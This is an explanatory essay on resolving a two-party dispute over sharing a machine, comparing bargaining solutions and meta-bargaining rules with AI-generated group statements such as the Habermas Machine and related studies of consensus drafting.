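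In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful variant in which each party gets exactly what the other thinks is fair for them. Ben thinks Ana should have 28 days and Ana thinks Ben should have 30, so they get those days and the machine is idle for the remaining 26. Together they earn $86,000, compared with $112,000 under Ben's standard and $138,000 under Ana's.

This arrangement leaves some days idle, but neither party can gain by exaggerating. If Ben claims that fairness entitles him to 60 days, Ana's share falls to 24, but he still gets 30. One commenter pointed out that Ben doesn't lose anything either, so he could cut Ana's share out of spite or carelessness without reducing his own. In Yudkowsky's version, exaggerating would reduce Ben's share too.

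*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes this idea. Each player has a set of outcomes they don't consider exploitative, and from the outcomes in both sets, the players choose one that neither can improve on without hurting the other. In one example, each player wants slightly more than an even share and, for every point they fall short, reduces what they would have allowed the other by a tenth of a point. They end up with about 0.77 points each, although they could have had 1 each.

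If Ana and Ben apply the same 10% penalty, Ana gets about 26.4 days, Ben gets about 24.5, and the machine is idle for 33. If Ben then claims 60 days instead of 56, he loses about $850. The extra seven idle days make exaggeration expensive, but Ben also gains by moving towards Ana's standard, whether or not he believes in it. Another commenter observed that two people who honestly disagree do better with no penalty.

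The larger difficulty is that Ana and Ben can both see the idle days. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) argues that rational parties won't agree to a procedure if they know they may renegotiate its result afterwards. After receiving 28 and 30 days, Ana and Ben would probably share the other 26 equally and finish with 41 and 43. But if Ben expects this, he again gains by exaggerating. A claim of 60 days would leave 30 idle days to share, so he would finish with 45 and Ana with 39. The idle days deter exaggeration only if Ana and Ben can commit to leaving them unused.

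Ana and Ben might find it easier to commit if a third party got the days they leave unclaimed, as one commenter suggested. If the 26 days went to a local school, the machine would be in use and neither Ana nor Ben would gain by exaggerating, provided the school didn't quietly give some of the days back.

Another comment proposed accepting an unfair offer only some of the time. In the four-round game, the first player could accept (11,13) with a probability of 80%, and otherwise both would get 8. The second player would then expect 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, no more than (12,12) gives. Ana could likewise accept Ben's proposal with a probability of about 54%, so that he expects $30,000. But she would also expect only $30,000, and there would be a 46% chance that the machine stood idle for all 84 days. Armstrong's variant also gives Ben $30,000 but gives Ana far more.

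### Making a breakdown cheaper

Yudkowsky's post assumed that each party already has some definition of a fair result. In 2022, another post on the same forum introduced one such definition, the ROSE value, which is meant to resist threats. If Ana and Ben both adopted it, they would have no conflict and no need to waste anything. But they already hold different standards, and the ROSE value would be a third.

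*Safe Pareto improvements* don't require a shared standard. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines them as changes to how parties bargain that make everyone better off, whatever strategies they started with. The agenda is mainly about powerful AI systems that can bind themselves in advance. Two such systems could each commit to demanding 60% of some resource before either learned what the other had done.

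One remedy is a renegotiation clause. Each system keeps its original demand but adds that, if the demands clash, it will propose something better for both sides than open conflict, and will accept if the two proposals match. Earlier work by DiGiovanni and colleagues describes conditions under which neither side then does worse than by giving in completely. Giving in completely would get Ana 28 days or Ben 30. Under those conditions, a breakdown would therefore leave them with at least the shares from Armstrong's variant instead of nothing.

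However, this removes the penalty for holding out. Ben would get 30 days by giving in and at least 30 by refusing, so he has no selfish reason to compromise, and Ana is in the same position with her 28. DiGiovanni recognizes the related problem that parties may demand more when they expect a clash to be less harmful. Others may then take part only if they can be sure this won't happen, and how to ensure that is still an open question. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), outside participants at a workshop before the agenda's publication stressed the need for more conceptual work.

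For two people with a machine, the mediator could suggest something much simpler. Ana has never disputed 30 of Ben's days, and Ben has never disputed 28 of Ana's, so they can start using those 58 days while they talk about the other 26. This would take some pressure off the talks, but it would also stop them losing money on days nobody disputes.

### Bargaining over the rule

*Meta-bargaining* is bargaining over which bargaining solution to use. *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012) traces the idea to *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986), which modeled it as a game.

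Each player names a bargaining solution and demands what it would give them. If the demands are incompatible, the players discard every outcome that gives either player more than that player demanded. They then apply the same solutions to the remaining outcomes, make new demands and repeat. They may name only solutions that satisfy the axioms of efficiency, symmetry, independence of scale, and risk sensitivity (a party does no worse when the opponent is more risk-averse). *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* proves that, among these, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem, meaning that if both players name it, neither can gain by naming another.

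Suppose Ana names the Nash solution and Ben names Kalai–Smorodinsky. She demands 42 days and he demands 48, which is six too many in total. They discard every division that gives her more than 42 days or him more than 48. The Nash solution still gives Ana 42, since removing other divisions doesn't change it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on each party's best possible result, and Ben's has fallen from 72 days to 48, so he can now demand only 44.8. His next demands are 43.4 and 42.7, approaching 42. If both had named Kalai–Smorodinsky, Ana would have received 36 days, so she gains six by naming Nash instead.

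This game doesn't allow Ana's and Ben's real standards, because both depend on the scale of the payoffs. If they used them anyway, the first step would cap Ana at $108,000 and Ben at $56,000. Giving Ana 54 days and Ben 30 would still be possible and would still produce the highest total, and giving Ana 28 and Ben 56 would still produce equal earnings, so Ana and Ben would repeat their demands forever. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, designed a game that allows every bargaining solution and any number of players, and that game also supports the Nash solution.

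These theorems are about which solution is most advantageous for a negotiator to name. Ana and Ben didn't choose their standards for strategic advantage, and if either named the Nash solution because it was the best strategy, they would be misstating what they believe. The theorems may help a mediator predict how calculating negotiators will behave, but they don't give Ben a reason to think that 42 days is fair.

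The result also depends on the procedure. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) describes a procedure that repeatedly improves the disagreement point, or fallback, until it reaches the Pareto frontier. In a natural version, each round raises each party's fallback to the smaller of the two shares proposed for them. After the first round, Ana is sure of 28 days and Ben of 30. Her standard ignores the fallback and again recommends 54 days for her and 30 for him. If Ben's standard is equal gains over the fallback, it now recommends 36.7 for her and 47.3 for him, so her guarantee rises to 36.7 while his stays at 30. Her guarantee then rises to 42.4, then 46.3, and keeps approaching 54, so the procedure ends at the division she wanted.

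It does so because Ben's standard responds to concessions and Ana's doesn't, much as the flexible programs gave way to rigid partners. If Ben insists on equal total earnings instead of equal gains, his standard doesn't depend on the fallback either. The guarantees then stay at 28 and 30 days, and the other 26 days remain idle.

Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed that van Damme's mechanism can fail to reach an efficient settlement and proposed a modified version that leads to the same conclusions. Other designs favor other standards. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies Chun's mechanism so that the egalitarian solution is the only one that is always an equilibrium. Ben could reasonably ask for that mechanism for the same reason that Ana might ask for the rising fallback.

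Ana's and Ben's own standards can also lead to the Nash solution. If each of Ana's dollars counts for only half a point, the Nash division of 42 days each satisfies both standards. Matveenko, in *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights*, credits Shapley with this link and asks whether the parties could arrive at such weights through repeated rounds of reconciliation. Ana and Ben would first have to agree that a dollar counts for less when Ana earns it, which neither believes.

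### Tossing a coin or splitting the difference

A fair coin could decide whether to use Ana's standard or Ben's. Ana would get either 54 or 28 days, an average of 41, and Ben would get 30 or 56, an average of 43. Since the frontier is a straight line, they could skip the coin and divide the days 41 to 43, which would earn Ana $82,000 and Ben $43,000.

If the frontier were curved, the point halfway between two settlements would fall short of it, so the parties would have to use that point as a new starting point. *The Averaging Mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) justifies a meta-bargaining rule by a step-by-step procedure and lists properties that no other rule shares.

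The coin toss and the average give the same expected earnings, but one can suit a party much better than the other. If Ben has a $50,000 loan to repay, the coin toss gives him an even chance of repaying it, while a guaranteed $43,000 would not be enough. If he needs $40,000 to keep his business open, he should prefer the average. The mediator should ask both parties what each amount would mean to them before proposing a coin toss or the average.

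One objection to splitting the difference is that it treats the parties' principles as if they were bids to be averaged. Ana wants 54 days because the machine is more productive when she uses it, and that is no reason for her to have 41. The average follows neither standard, while a coin toss follows one fully and ignores the other. Defenders of the coin toss can answer that it is meant to give two people an equal say when neither can persuade the other, not to produce a result both think is fair. This is also a principle of equality, but it applies to their opinions rather than their earnings, so Ana could accept it without accepting Ben's standard.

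A second objection is that averaging rewards extreme proposals. If Ben asked for his full 72 days, the average would give him 51, eight more than before. Ana couldn't respond by asking for more, because she is already asking for all the days she can use. The mediator can limit this problem by averaging only proposals that follow from an impartial standard. No impartial standard under which more income is better than less gives Ben more than 56 days.

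That remedy requires the mediator to judge the standards, because a coin flip looks neutral only after someone has decided that both are reasonable enough to get an equal chance. If Ana's standard were that the machine goes to whoever's name comes first in the alphabet, few mediators would give it an even chance.

*Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) takes a different approach, using a procedure of offers and counter-offers for two parties who can't pay each other. It aims at a compromise that treats both symmetrically. The basic version has no outside option, and the paper leaves experiments with people to future research. It notes that their results may depend on how the second party reacts to the opening offer, because people care about more than their own share. Ben might reject an offer that seemed unfair to him, as many of the weaker players did in the hen experiment.

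### Choosing before anyone knows who gains

The philosopher John Rawls suggested judging principles from behind a *veil of ignorance*, where nobody knows which position they will occupy. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) tested this in five experiments with 2,508 participants. They chose between two principles for an AI assistant helping a group, either raising the group's total or giving priority to the worst-off, which is close to the choice between Ana's standard and Ben's. Participants who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did. They also explained their choices more often in terms of fairness, and were more likely to keep to them after learning their position.

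A self-interested person behind the veil would probably side with Ana, even if the preceding point seems to support Ben. With an even chance of being either of them, that person would expect $69,000 under Ana's standard and $56,000 under Ben's. Even someone cautious enough to value every doubling of income equally would narrowly prefer Ana's, because the product of the two incomes is higher (3,240 against 3,136, with incomes in thousands of dollars). Only someone more cautious would choose Ben's. Weidinger and colleagues found that attitudes to risk did not adequately explain their participants' choices, so the participants seem to have been expressing a view about fairness instead of betting on their own position.

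The veil therefore removes self-interest but not sincere disagreement. Ana and Ben have both said they would keep their standards if their positions were reversed, and they would presumably say the same if they didn't know their positions. Choosing a rule in advance would be more useful if they were going to share a second machine next year, because neither would yet have a particular number of days to defend.

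Larger groups can vote on a rule, but Ana and Ben have one vote each and would tie. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues trained an AI system to design a rule that players would vote for. The rule divided the proceeds of a group investment game in which some players started with more money. It partly corrected the initial inequality, penalized people who contributed little, and won a majority against the alternatives.

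*Bargaining Over Bias* (2026) simulated 20 stakeholders choosing fairness settings for an AI system, such as how much disparity between groups to allow and how much accuracy to give up. The proposed method, Median-then-Nash, uses medians to narrow the choice and then applies Nash bargaining. It reached agreement in all 150 rounds, while a unanimity rule never did. Its welfare score was 4.06, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone.

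Medians are useful because an extreme demand can't move them far. Suppose five people propose giving Ana 28, 30, 36, 42 and 54 days. The median is 36 and the mean is 38. If the last person asks for 84 instead, the median is still 36, but the mean rises to 44. With only two people, the median is by convention the average of their proposals, so for Ana and Ben the first stage would produce 41 days and offer no protection against exaggeration.

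The reported improvement is also not fully neutral, because the simulation defined welfare as the sum of the stakeholders' satisfaction. Ana would use that kind of measure, but Ben would look at how satisfied the least satisfied stakeholder was. The simulation gave stakeholders preferences over settings but did not test whether any of them would consider a median a fair way to overrule their convictions.

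### Why agreeing on a procedure can still be easier

Each of these procedures depends on a view about what matters. The coin gives each person an equal say, and the sum of satisfaction counts every point equally, whoever receives it. Armstrong's variant allows idle days to prevent exploitation, which someone who thinks like Ana may find absurd. Stastny and colleagues call rules for choosing between standards higher-order norms, and note that parties can disagree about those too. Ana and Ben may then need a procedure for choosing a procedure, then another for choosing that one, with no logical reason why the series must end.

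If Ana and Ben can calculate the results, asking them to agree on a method for settling their disagreement may only restart the same argument in more technical language. Ana can see that the rising fallback gives her 54 days if Ben wants equal gains, and Ben can see that the average gives him 13 more days than the rising fallback does.

Parties agree on a procedure more easily when they can't yet tell whom it favors. A mediator could take each party's earnings and invoices in confidence and ask both to choose a procedure before they see each other's figures. Ana would know that she earns $2,000 a day, but without Ben's figure she couldn't tell whether productive use would give her 54 days or 12. Ana and Ben can't do this for the present machine because they already know each other's figures.

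A settlement is also easier to reach when they expect to share a machine for several seasons. They could use Ana's standard in the first season and Ben's in the second. If daily earnings stayed the same, they would average 41 and 43 days, and each would have their own standard followed fully half the time. A coin toss could decide whose standard goes first, and losing it would matter far less than losing a toss that decided the standard for every season.

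Sometimes the remaining procedures give such similar results that arguing costs more than giving way. The average gives Ana 41 days and the Nash solution gives her 42. That day is worth $2,000 to her and $1,000 to Ben. Under the 41–43 division, each day the machine stands idle costs her about $980 on average and him about $510, so after three days of arguing, both would have lost more than they could gain.

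None of this helps a party who thinks the other's standard is too wrong to deserve a chance. If Ben believes that letting Ana earn more than three times as much would be exploitation, he has no reason to accept a coin toss that might require it, even a fair one. Before proposing a lottery or a vote, the mediator should ask whether each party would accept losing, because a party who agrees only in the hope of winning may well reject the result. If Ben wouldn't accept losing, the mediator can still propose that they start using the 58 undisputed days, which doesn't require either of them to accept the other's standard or a procedure for choosing between the two standards.

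## Drafting a statement that all parties can endorse

Ana and Ben can sign the same sentence without sharing a standard or even a procedure, because people often endorse the same words for different reasons. A *group statement* is a text that a mediator writes for every member of a group to endorse, and a language model can produce dozens of candidate wordings in seconds. But the wordings Ana and Ben would endorse most readily may leave out who gets the machine on any given day.

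### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known system for writing group statements is the Habermas Machine. Google DeepMind named it after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports its developers' tests of the system on 5,734 people in the UK.

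The participants, usually in groups of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each had five minutes to write an opinion in private, and the opinions averaged 65 words. The participants never spoke to each other. In caucus mediation, human mediators also meet each party separately before proposing anything.

The machine consists of two language models. One writes candidate statements based on everyone's opinions. The other, a *personalized reward model*, predicts how strongly a given person would endorse a given statement. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained one for an earlier version of the system, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They asked people to write an opinion and then rate their agreement with six statements on a seven-point scale. They turned the ratings into pairs, dropped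 the pairs where the ratings were a point or less apart, and trained the model to pick the statement that the person had rated higher. The trained model scores a candidate statement using only the question, one person's opinion and the statement itself.

The machine uses these scores to simulate elections among the members. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as having two levels. In the first, the machine writes 16 candidate statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and picks a winner using a voting rule called the Schulze method. It does this four times. In the second, the members themselves rank the four winners, and the same rule picks one.

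Each member then writes a private critique of the winning statement. The machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to write new candidates, which the members rank again. Finally, they choose between the best revised statement and the best original one. A full round takes about 15 minutes.

### What participants thought of the statements

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators received some training and were promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but the researchers found that participants endorsed them more strongly even after adjusting for length.

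This lead is modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. They also had no critique round, whereas a human mediator would normally hear the parties' objections and try again. The experiment therefore compares two ways of writing a draft, and is weak evidence about who would be better at getting a group from a draft to an agreement.

A group of 155 people who had not taken part judged the same statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority view or summarized the opinions fairly, which is the question closest to a mediator's concern. The article's summary page nevertheless lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages.

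The critiques helped. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in all, participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. To test whether they preferred it only because they had put more work into it, the researchers ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine wrote some of the new statements without using the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that did not.

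The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller camp's share from the larger camp's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points, and in one set of groups the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The score did not change in 75 groups that only read each other's opinions. But an exploratory analysis found a similar effect in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so private opinions and a good draft may be enough to reduce division, whoever writes the draft.

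Minority views influenced the statements more than they influenced the participants. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36, more than their share of the group. But the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in only 20% to 26%. We can't infer much about Ana and Ben from these results, since neither of them is a majority.

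Bakker and colleagues tested whether the earlier system's statements reflected the views of the particular group by silently leaving out some members' opinions. Those members agreed with the resulting statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, but rated the quality of the writing about the same. On questions that had divided the group, some statement won at least mild agreement from everyone in 40.8% of rounds.

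Both systems used Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and current models write far better. The 56% therefore reflects what an older model could do, though the finding that critiques improve a draft probably depends less on the model. A bigger limitation for mediators is that the participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement on a topic like the voting age, whereas Ana loses $2,000 for each day she concedes to Ben.

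### Critics and successors

Some critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, so a machine that optimizes for it may work against the kind of free discussion he had in mind. Palomo Hernández examines the norms and values that the designers built into the machine when they chose, for example, what to optimize and how to combine opinions.

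The developers answer that a group statement need not express a single view, because people may endorse it as a fair record of what they still disagree about. This works well for a citizens' assembly, and often for a mediator too, but Ana and Ben could endorse such a record while their machine remains idle.

*Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because participants in these systems must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. An experiment by Shao (2026) gives a reason to be careful. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and replayed each discussion with language models, one per participant, each starting from that person's first answer. In the most closely matched comparisons, the models reached full consensus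 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had. About a fifth of the people never posted anything, while the models almost always did.

The gap may be larger or smaller for Ana and Ben, because their dispute, unlike a logic puzzle, has no right answer. But a mediator that simulates them and presents what the simulations agree on as something they would accept could easily be wrong. The mediator can use predicted agreement to decide which drafts to show Ana and Ben, and should then ask them what they think.

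### Choosing whose agreement counts

A mediator with predicted scores for several drafts has to combine them somehow. Bakker and colleagues used a family of formulas from welfare economics. For two people with scores *a* and *b*, it is

*W* = ((*a*^(1 − *α*) + *b*^(1 − *α*))/2)^(1/(1 − *α*)),

where *α* measures how much the formula dislikes inequality. When *α* is zero, *W* is the average score. As *α* approaches one, *W* approaches the square root of *a* × *b*, so the draft with the largest product wins. As *α* grows without limit, *W* approaches the lower of the two scores. These are the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian solutions again, except that they now measure agreement with a text instead of income. Suppose a reward model gives three drafts these scores out of ten:

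| Draft | Ana | Ben | Sum | Product | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly about output | 10 | 3 | **13** | 30 | 3 |
| Output, with a minimum for Ben | 8 | 4 | 12 | **32** | 4 |
| Equal weight to both concerns | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | **5** |

Each rule picks a different draft, so the dispute about fairness becomes a dispute about how to choose the text. As with utilities, an 8 from Ana may not mean the same as an 8 from Ben.

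In practice, the choice of rule made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues had their model select statements under each of the three rules and asked the groups to rate them. Statements chosen under a given rule did not reliably score best by that rule. The only clear difference was that statements chosen for the highest average pleased the least satisfied member more than statements chosen to please that member. The researchers suspect that their system already tended to please dissenters under every rule. Prediction errors may also have contributed, because one bad prediction can determine the lowest of several scores.

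I don't expect that result to hold for Ana and Ben once the drafts contain numbers. A paragraph about speed limits can mention everyone's concerns, but giving Ana another day means Ben gets one fewer.

The Habermas Machine uses only rankings, so it doesn't have to compare scores. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that holding an election after the drafting leaves the language model in control of the agenda, because people can choose only among the texts it wrote. They instead apply a fairness rule during the writing. They give a language model each person's opinion and use it to estimate how likely that person would be to write each possible next fragment. They then search for the text that best suits the person it suits least.

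Each statement was scored by how improbable it was under the model standing in for the least satisfied person, and lower was better. The new method averaged 2.87 and the original Habermas Machine 15.69. But the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, both guided the new method's search and did the scoring, while the Habermas Machine's text came from a different model. There were only three test questions, and no people rated the new statements. In a separate test, the model's scores correlated only weakly with people's ratings.

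Blair and Larson also describe a lottery over statements that maximizes the product of the parties' expected scores. Under this lottery, no group could do better by assigning its share of the probability to statements of its choice. With two parties, each share is half, so Ana and Ben each get an expected score at least half of what their own favorite text would give them. This resembles the coin toss between their standards, though a lottery over wording makes little sense if both have to sign whichever statement is drawn.

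A mediator could also write several statements. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, surveyed 100 US residents about abortion and produced five statements to represent them. With five statements for 100 people, their rule treats any group of 20 as large enough to deserve its own. If some possible statement would suit all 20 to a certain degree, at least one of them must be assigned a statement that suits them that well. In a second sample of 100 people, 84 felt that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, extend the guarantee to models that predict people's views imperfectly. If the predictions are off by up to *β*, the guarantee weakens by up to 2*β*, plus any error in finding the best statements.

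With two people and two statements, this method would give Ana and Ben each a statement of their own view. A mediator could use these statements to check that it has understood Ana and Ben, but this would not bring them closer to a settlement.

### Why an election fails with two voters

The Schulze method compares every pair of candidates and counts how many voters prefer each. One candidate ranks above another if it has a chain of wins over the other, either direct or through other candidates, that is stronger than any chain leading back. The Habermas Machine uses this method partly because it keeps very similar statements from splitting the vote.

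With two voters, every contest between two drafts ends 2–0 or 1–1. If both parties prefer draft X to draft Y and Y to Z, they also both prefer X to Z, so a chain of 2–0 wins adds nothing new. One draft can therefore rank above another only when both parties prefer it. The election discards every draft that both parties like less than some other draft, and the remaining drafts tie.

Suppose the mediator has five drafts, and Ana and Ben rank them as follows:

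| Draft | Ana's rank | Ben's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Ana 54 days, Ben 30 | 1 | 4 |
| Ana 41 days, Ben 43 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, but reopened every week | 3 | 3 |
| Ana 28 days, Ben 56 | 4 | 1 |
| No use until they agree on a standard | 5 | 5 |

The draft that leaves the machine unused loses 2–0 to all the others, and the weekly version loses 2–0 to the plain 41–43 division. The other three tie. The 41–43 draft is both parties' second choice, but it still only ties, because Ana prefers 54 days and Ben prefers 56. A random tiebreak would have a two-thirds chance of giving one party their favorite and the other their fourth choice.

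*Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (2024) notes that the Schulze method can produce a tie only when two contests have equal margins, which is unlikely with many voters. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) includes a tie-breaking procedure. With only Ana and Ben voting, ties are normal, so the tie-break effectively decides which draft wins. If their rankings of 16 drafts were unrelated, an average of about 3.4 drafts would survive, and if their rankings were exact opposites, all 16 would. A program that then shows whichever surviving draft it wrote first is choosing among those drafts for Ana and Ben.

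Chooi and colleagues instead criticize the Schulze method for letting a slight majority override everybody else. They propose a rule based on vetoes, the *proportional veto core*. A group containing 30% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of the candidate statements to it. Ana and Ben are each half of the electorate, so either can block any draft they rank below more than half of the list.

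In the example, Ana ranks three of the five drafts above the one that gives her 28 days, so she can block it. Ben can block the one that gives Ana 54. Together they can block any draft that they both rank below another. Only the 41–43 draft is left, which is a more sensible result than a three-way tie.

Whether a party can veto a draft depends on the other drafts on the list. Suppose the model writes 100 drafts, of which 55 are versions of Ana's proposal and 45 are versions of Ben's, and neither party cares about the differences between versions. Ana prefers 55 drafts to any version of Ben's, which is enough to block all of his, while Ben prefers only 45 to any version of hers, which is too few to block any. Ana wins because the model happened to write her proposal more often. Chooi and colleagues use the same construction, with evenly divided voters, to prove how many samples their method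 needs.

Chooi and colleagues recognize that the source of the drafts has to be acceptable to the voters. For two parties, the mediator could write half the drafts from Ana's account and half from Ben's. With 50 versions of each proposal, neither party could block the other's, and they would be tied again until somebody wrote a compromise. Chooi and colleagues tested the rule on opinions that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people, so it is not yet clear how real disputants would respond.

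The mediator doesn't need an election when there are only two people. It can predict how Ana and Ben would rank the drafts, remove any draft if both would prefer the same alternative, show them the rest, and ask each what would have to change for them to endorse one. Critiques improved the Habermas Machine's statements, and a mediator can ask two people for critiques as easily as five, because nobody has to be outvoted.

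### Agreeing on the days but not the reasons

The mediator could easily write a sentence that Ana and Ben would both endorse:

> We want the machine to be put to good use, and we want to share it in a way that is fair to both of us.

Ana would think of output when she read "good use", and Ben would think of equal earnings when he read "fair to both of us". A reward model would correctly predict high scores from both. But Ana could have any whole number of days from 12 to 54 while the machine stayed busy, and this sentence is compatible with all 43 of those divisions.

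A sentence can allocate days and still be easy to endorse:

> Ana may use the machine for 28 days and Ben for 30 while we settle the other 26.

Neither has ever disputed those 58 days. To allocate the rest, somebody has to give way, and the sentence might become:

> This season Ana will have the machine for 41 days and Ben for 43. Neither of us accepts this as a statement of what is fair.

Ana could sign because she gets 13 more days than under Ben's standard and the machine earns more. Ben could sign because he gets 13 more days than under Ana's standard and their incomes are closer. Neither has to accept the other's reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people accept a particular outcome without agreeing on the theory behind it. For example, people may agree to protect an endangered species for very different reasons.

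A strength of written agreements is that parties can accept the same terms without agreeing on the reasons for them. If the mediator added "because equal treatment requires it" to the 41–43 division of days, Ana might refuse to sign, even though the division itself hadn't changed. Mediators often want to explain a settlement, and a language model that has learned to justify its answers will probably do so without being asked. Here it should leave the explanation out, or record each party's reasons separately under their own name.

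Sunstein also discussed people who share a general principle but disagree about what it requires in a particular case. The sentence about good use and fairness states a principle of this kind. It can help at the start of a difficult conversation, when two people doubt that they agree on anything, but it can do harm as a settlement. Ana might turn up for her 54th day and Ben for his 56th, each sincerely believing that the other had broken a promise, when before signing they had only disagreed.

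The mediator can test a draft by asking Ana and Ben separately who will have the machine on a certain date. If their answers differ, the wording has hidden the dispute. The mediator can also ask which divisions the draft rules out. If a program generates many candidate settlements, the simplest safeguard is to reject any whose days don't add up to 84 before predicting how much Ana and Ben will like them.

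Agreements without shared reasons offer no guidance when something unexpected happens. Suppose the machine breaks down for 12 days. Under Ana's standard, she would still get 54 of the remaining 72 days and Ben would lose all 12. Under Ben's, Ana would lose four days and Ben eight, leaving them with 24 and 48. The 41–43 agreement contains no principle for dividing the loss. The mediator should therefore ask about breakdowns and cancellations while both parties are still willing to compromise, and add a clause such as "we will each give up half of any lost days".

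A statement can make a later decision easier even if it doesn't settle the dispute. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes this use with the phrase "economization on disagreements", borrowed from the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson. A group writes down where it agrees and where it legitimately differs, and leaves the difference to a vote or a structured negotiation. For Ana and Ben, such a statement could confirm the daily earnings and the 58 undisputed days.

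### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence from outside the laboratory. From April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, the researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organizations, to find statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could jointly support. More than 100 people took part.

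The organizers began with three separate dialogues, for Israeli Jews, for Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and for Palestinian citizens of Israel. Each group described its values, its hopes and its red lines, the things it would not do or would not accept from the other side. Some red lines matched. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza said they would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had listed talk of deporting Palestinians among the things they would not do. The organizers shared such results with the other groups before anyone met.

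Israeli Jews said that justifying the October 7 attack was a red line, but others worried that this wording would forbid any discussion of why the attack happened. The small group reviewing the results settled on a distinction between justifying the attack, or claiming it was morally right, and explaining what caused it. People on both sides could use that distinction without changing their views.

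About 120 people joined the final dialogue. They answered questions anonymously in Hebrew, Arabic or English and voted on each other's answers. The software ranked each answer by *max-min agreement*, which is its level of support in the group that supports it least. An answer with 80% support in all three groups therefore ranks above one with 95% in two groups and 60% in the third. This gives each side equal influence even if one sends more people. GPT-4 models condensed the best answers into short statements, which Israeli and Palestinian reviewers checked. The participants then voted on the final texts with no AI involved.

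They produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% support in every group, and five messages to people in the region, each with at least 84%. All three groups ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages as their first demand. The lowest figure, 84%, was for a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements, one of the more specific of the ten statements. Recognizing both peoples' right to self-determination got 96%.

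This is impressive in the circumstances, but the participants were peacebuilders who had volunteered, and the project had no control group. Konya and colleagues present it as a case study and warn against treating the results as the opinion of either population. They also say that ranking by agreement may favor bland statements over concrete ones, making it harder to find anything specific enough for a peace agreement. The statements mostly ask governments and the public to act. They don't divide land, water or money between the people who endorsed them, so endorsing them is more like Ana and Ben agreeing that the machine should run than agreeing on who runs it on which day.

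The safeguards are easier to apply to a dispute between two people than the results are. Max-min agreement is of little use there, because each "group" is one person, who either supports a text or doesn't. But Ana and Ben can each describe their red lines before they see a draft, check the mediator's summary of those red lines, and give the final answer themselves.

### Statements and formulas compared

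A bargaining solution and a group statement start from different information and fail in different ways.

| | Bargaining solution | Group statement |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The possible settlements, what each is worth to each party, and what happens without a deal | Each party's opinions and critiques, in their own words |
| Output | A particular settlement, such as 42 days each | A text, which may or may not contain a settlement |
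| Number of parties | Works with two | Suits larger groups; with two, an election usually ends in a tie |
| Left undecided | Why the parties should accept this formula, and anything the payoffs omit | Often who gets what, and what to do when circumstances change |

If Ben writes that he looked after the machine for years, a group statement can acknowledge it, which a formula can't do. But nobody can check that a statement is the best one available the way they can check by hand that a formula gives 42 days. The parties can only say whether they accept it.

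The two methods work well together if the mediator uses them for separate tasks. It can calculate several divisions, label each with the standard it follows, and let Ana and Ben pick one or negotiate another. It can then use the language model to draft the other terms, including the dates, the repairs and the 12 days the machine might be broken, and ask them both what the draft got wrong.

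## How a model can favour one party's framing unnoticed

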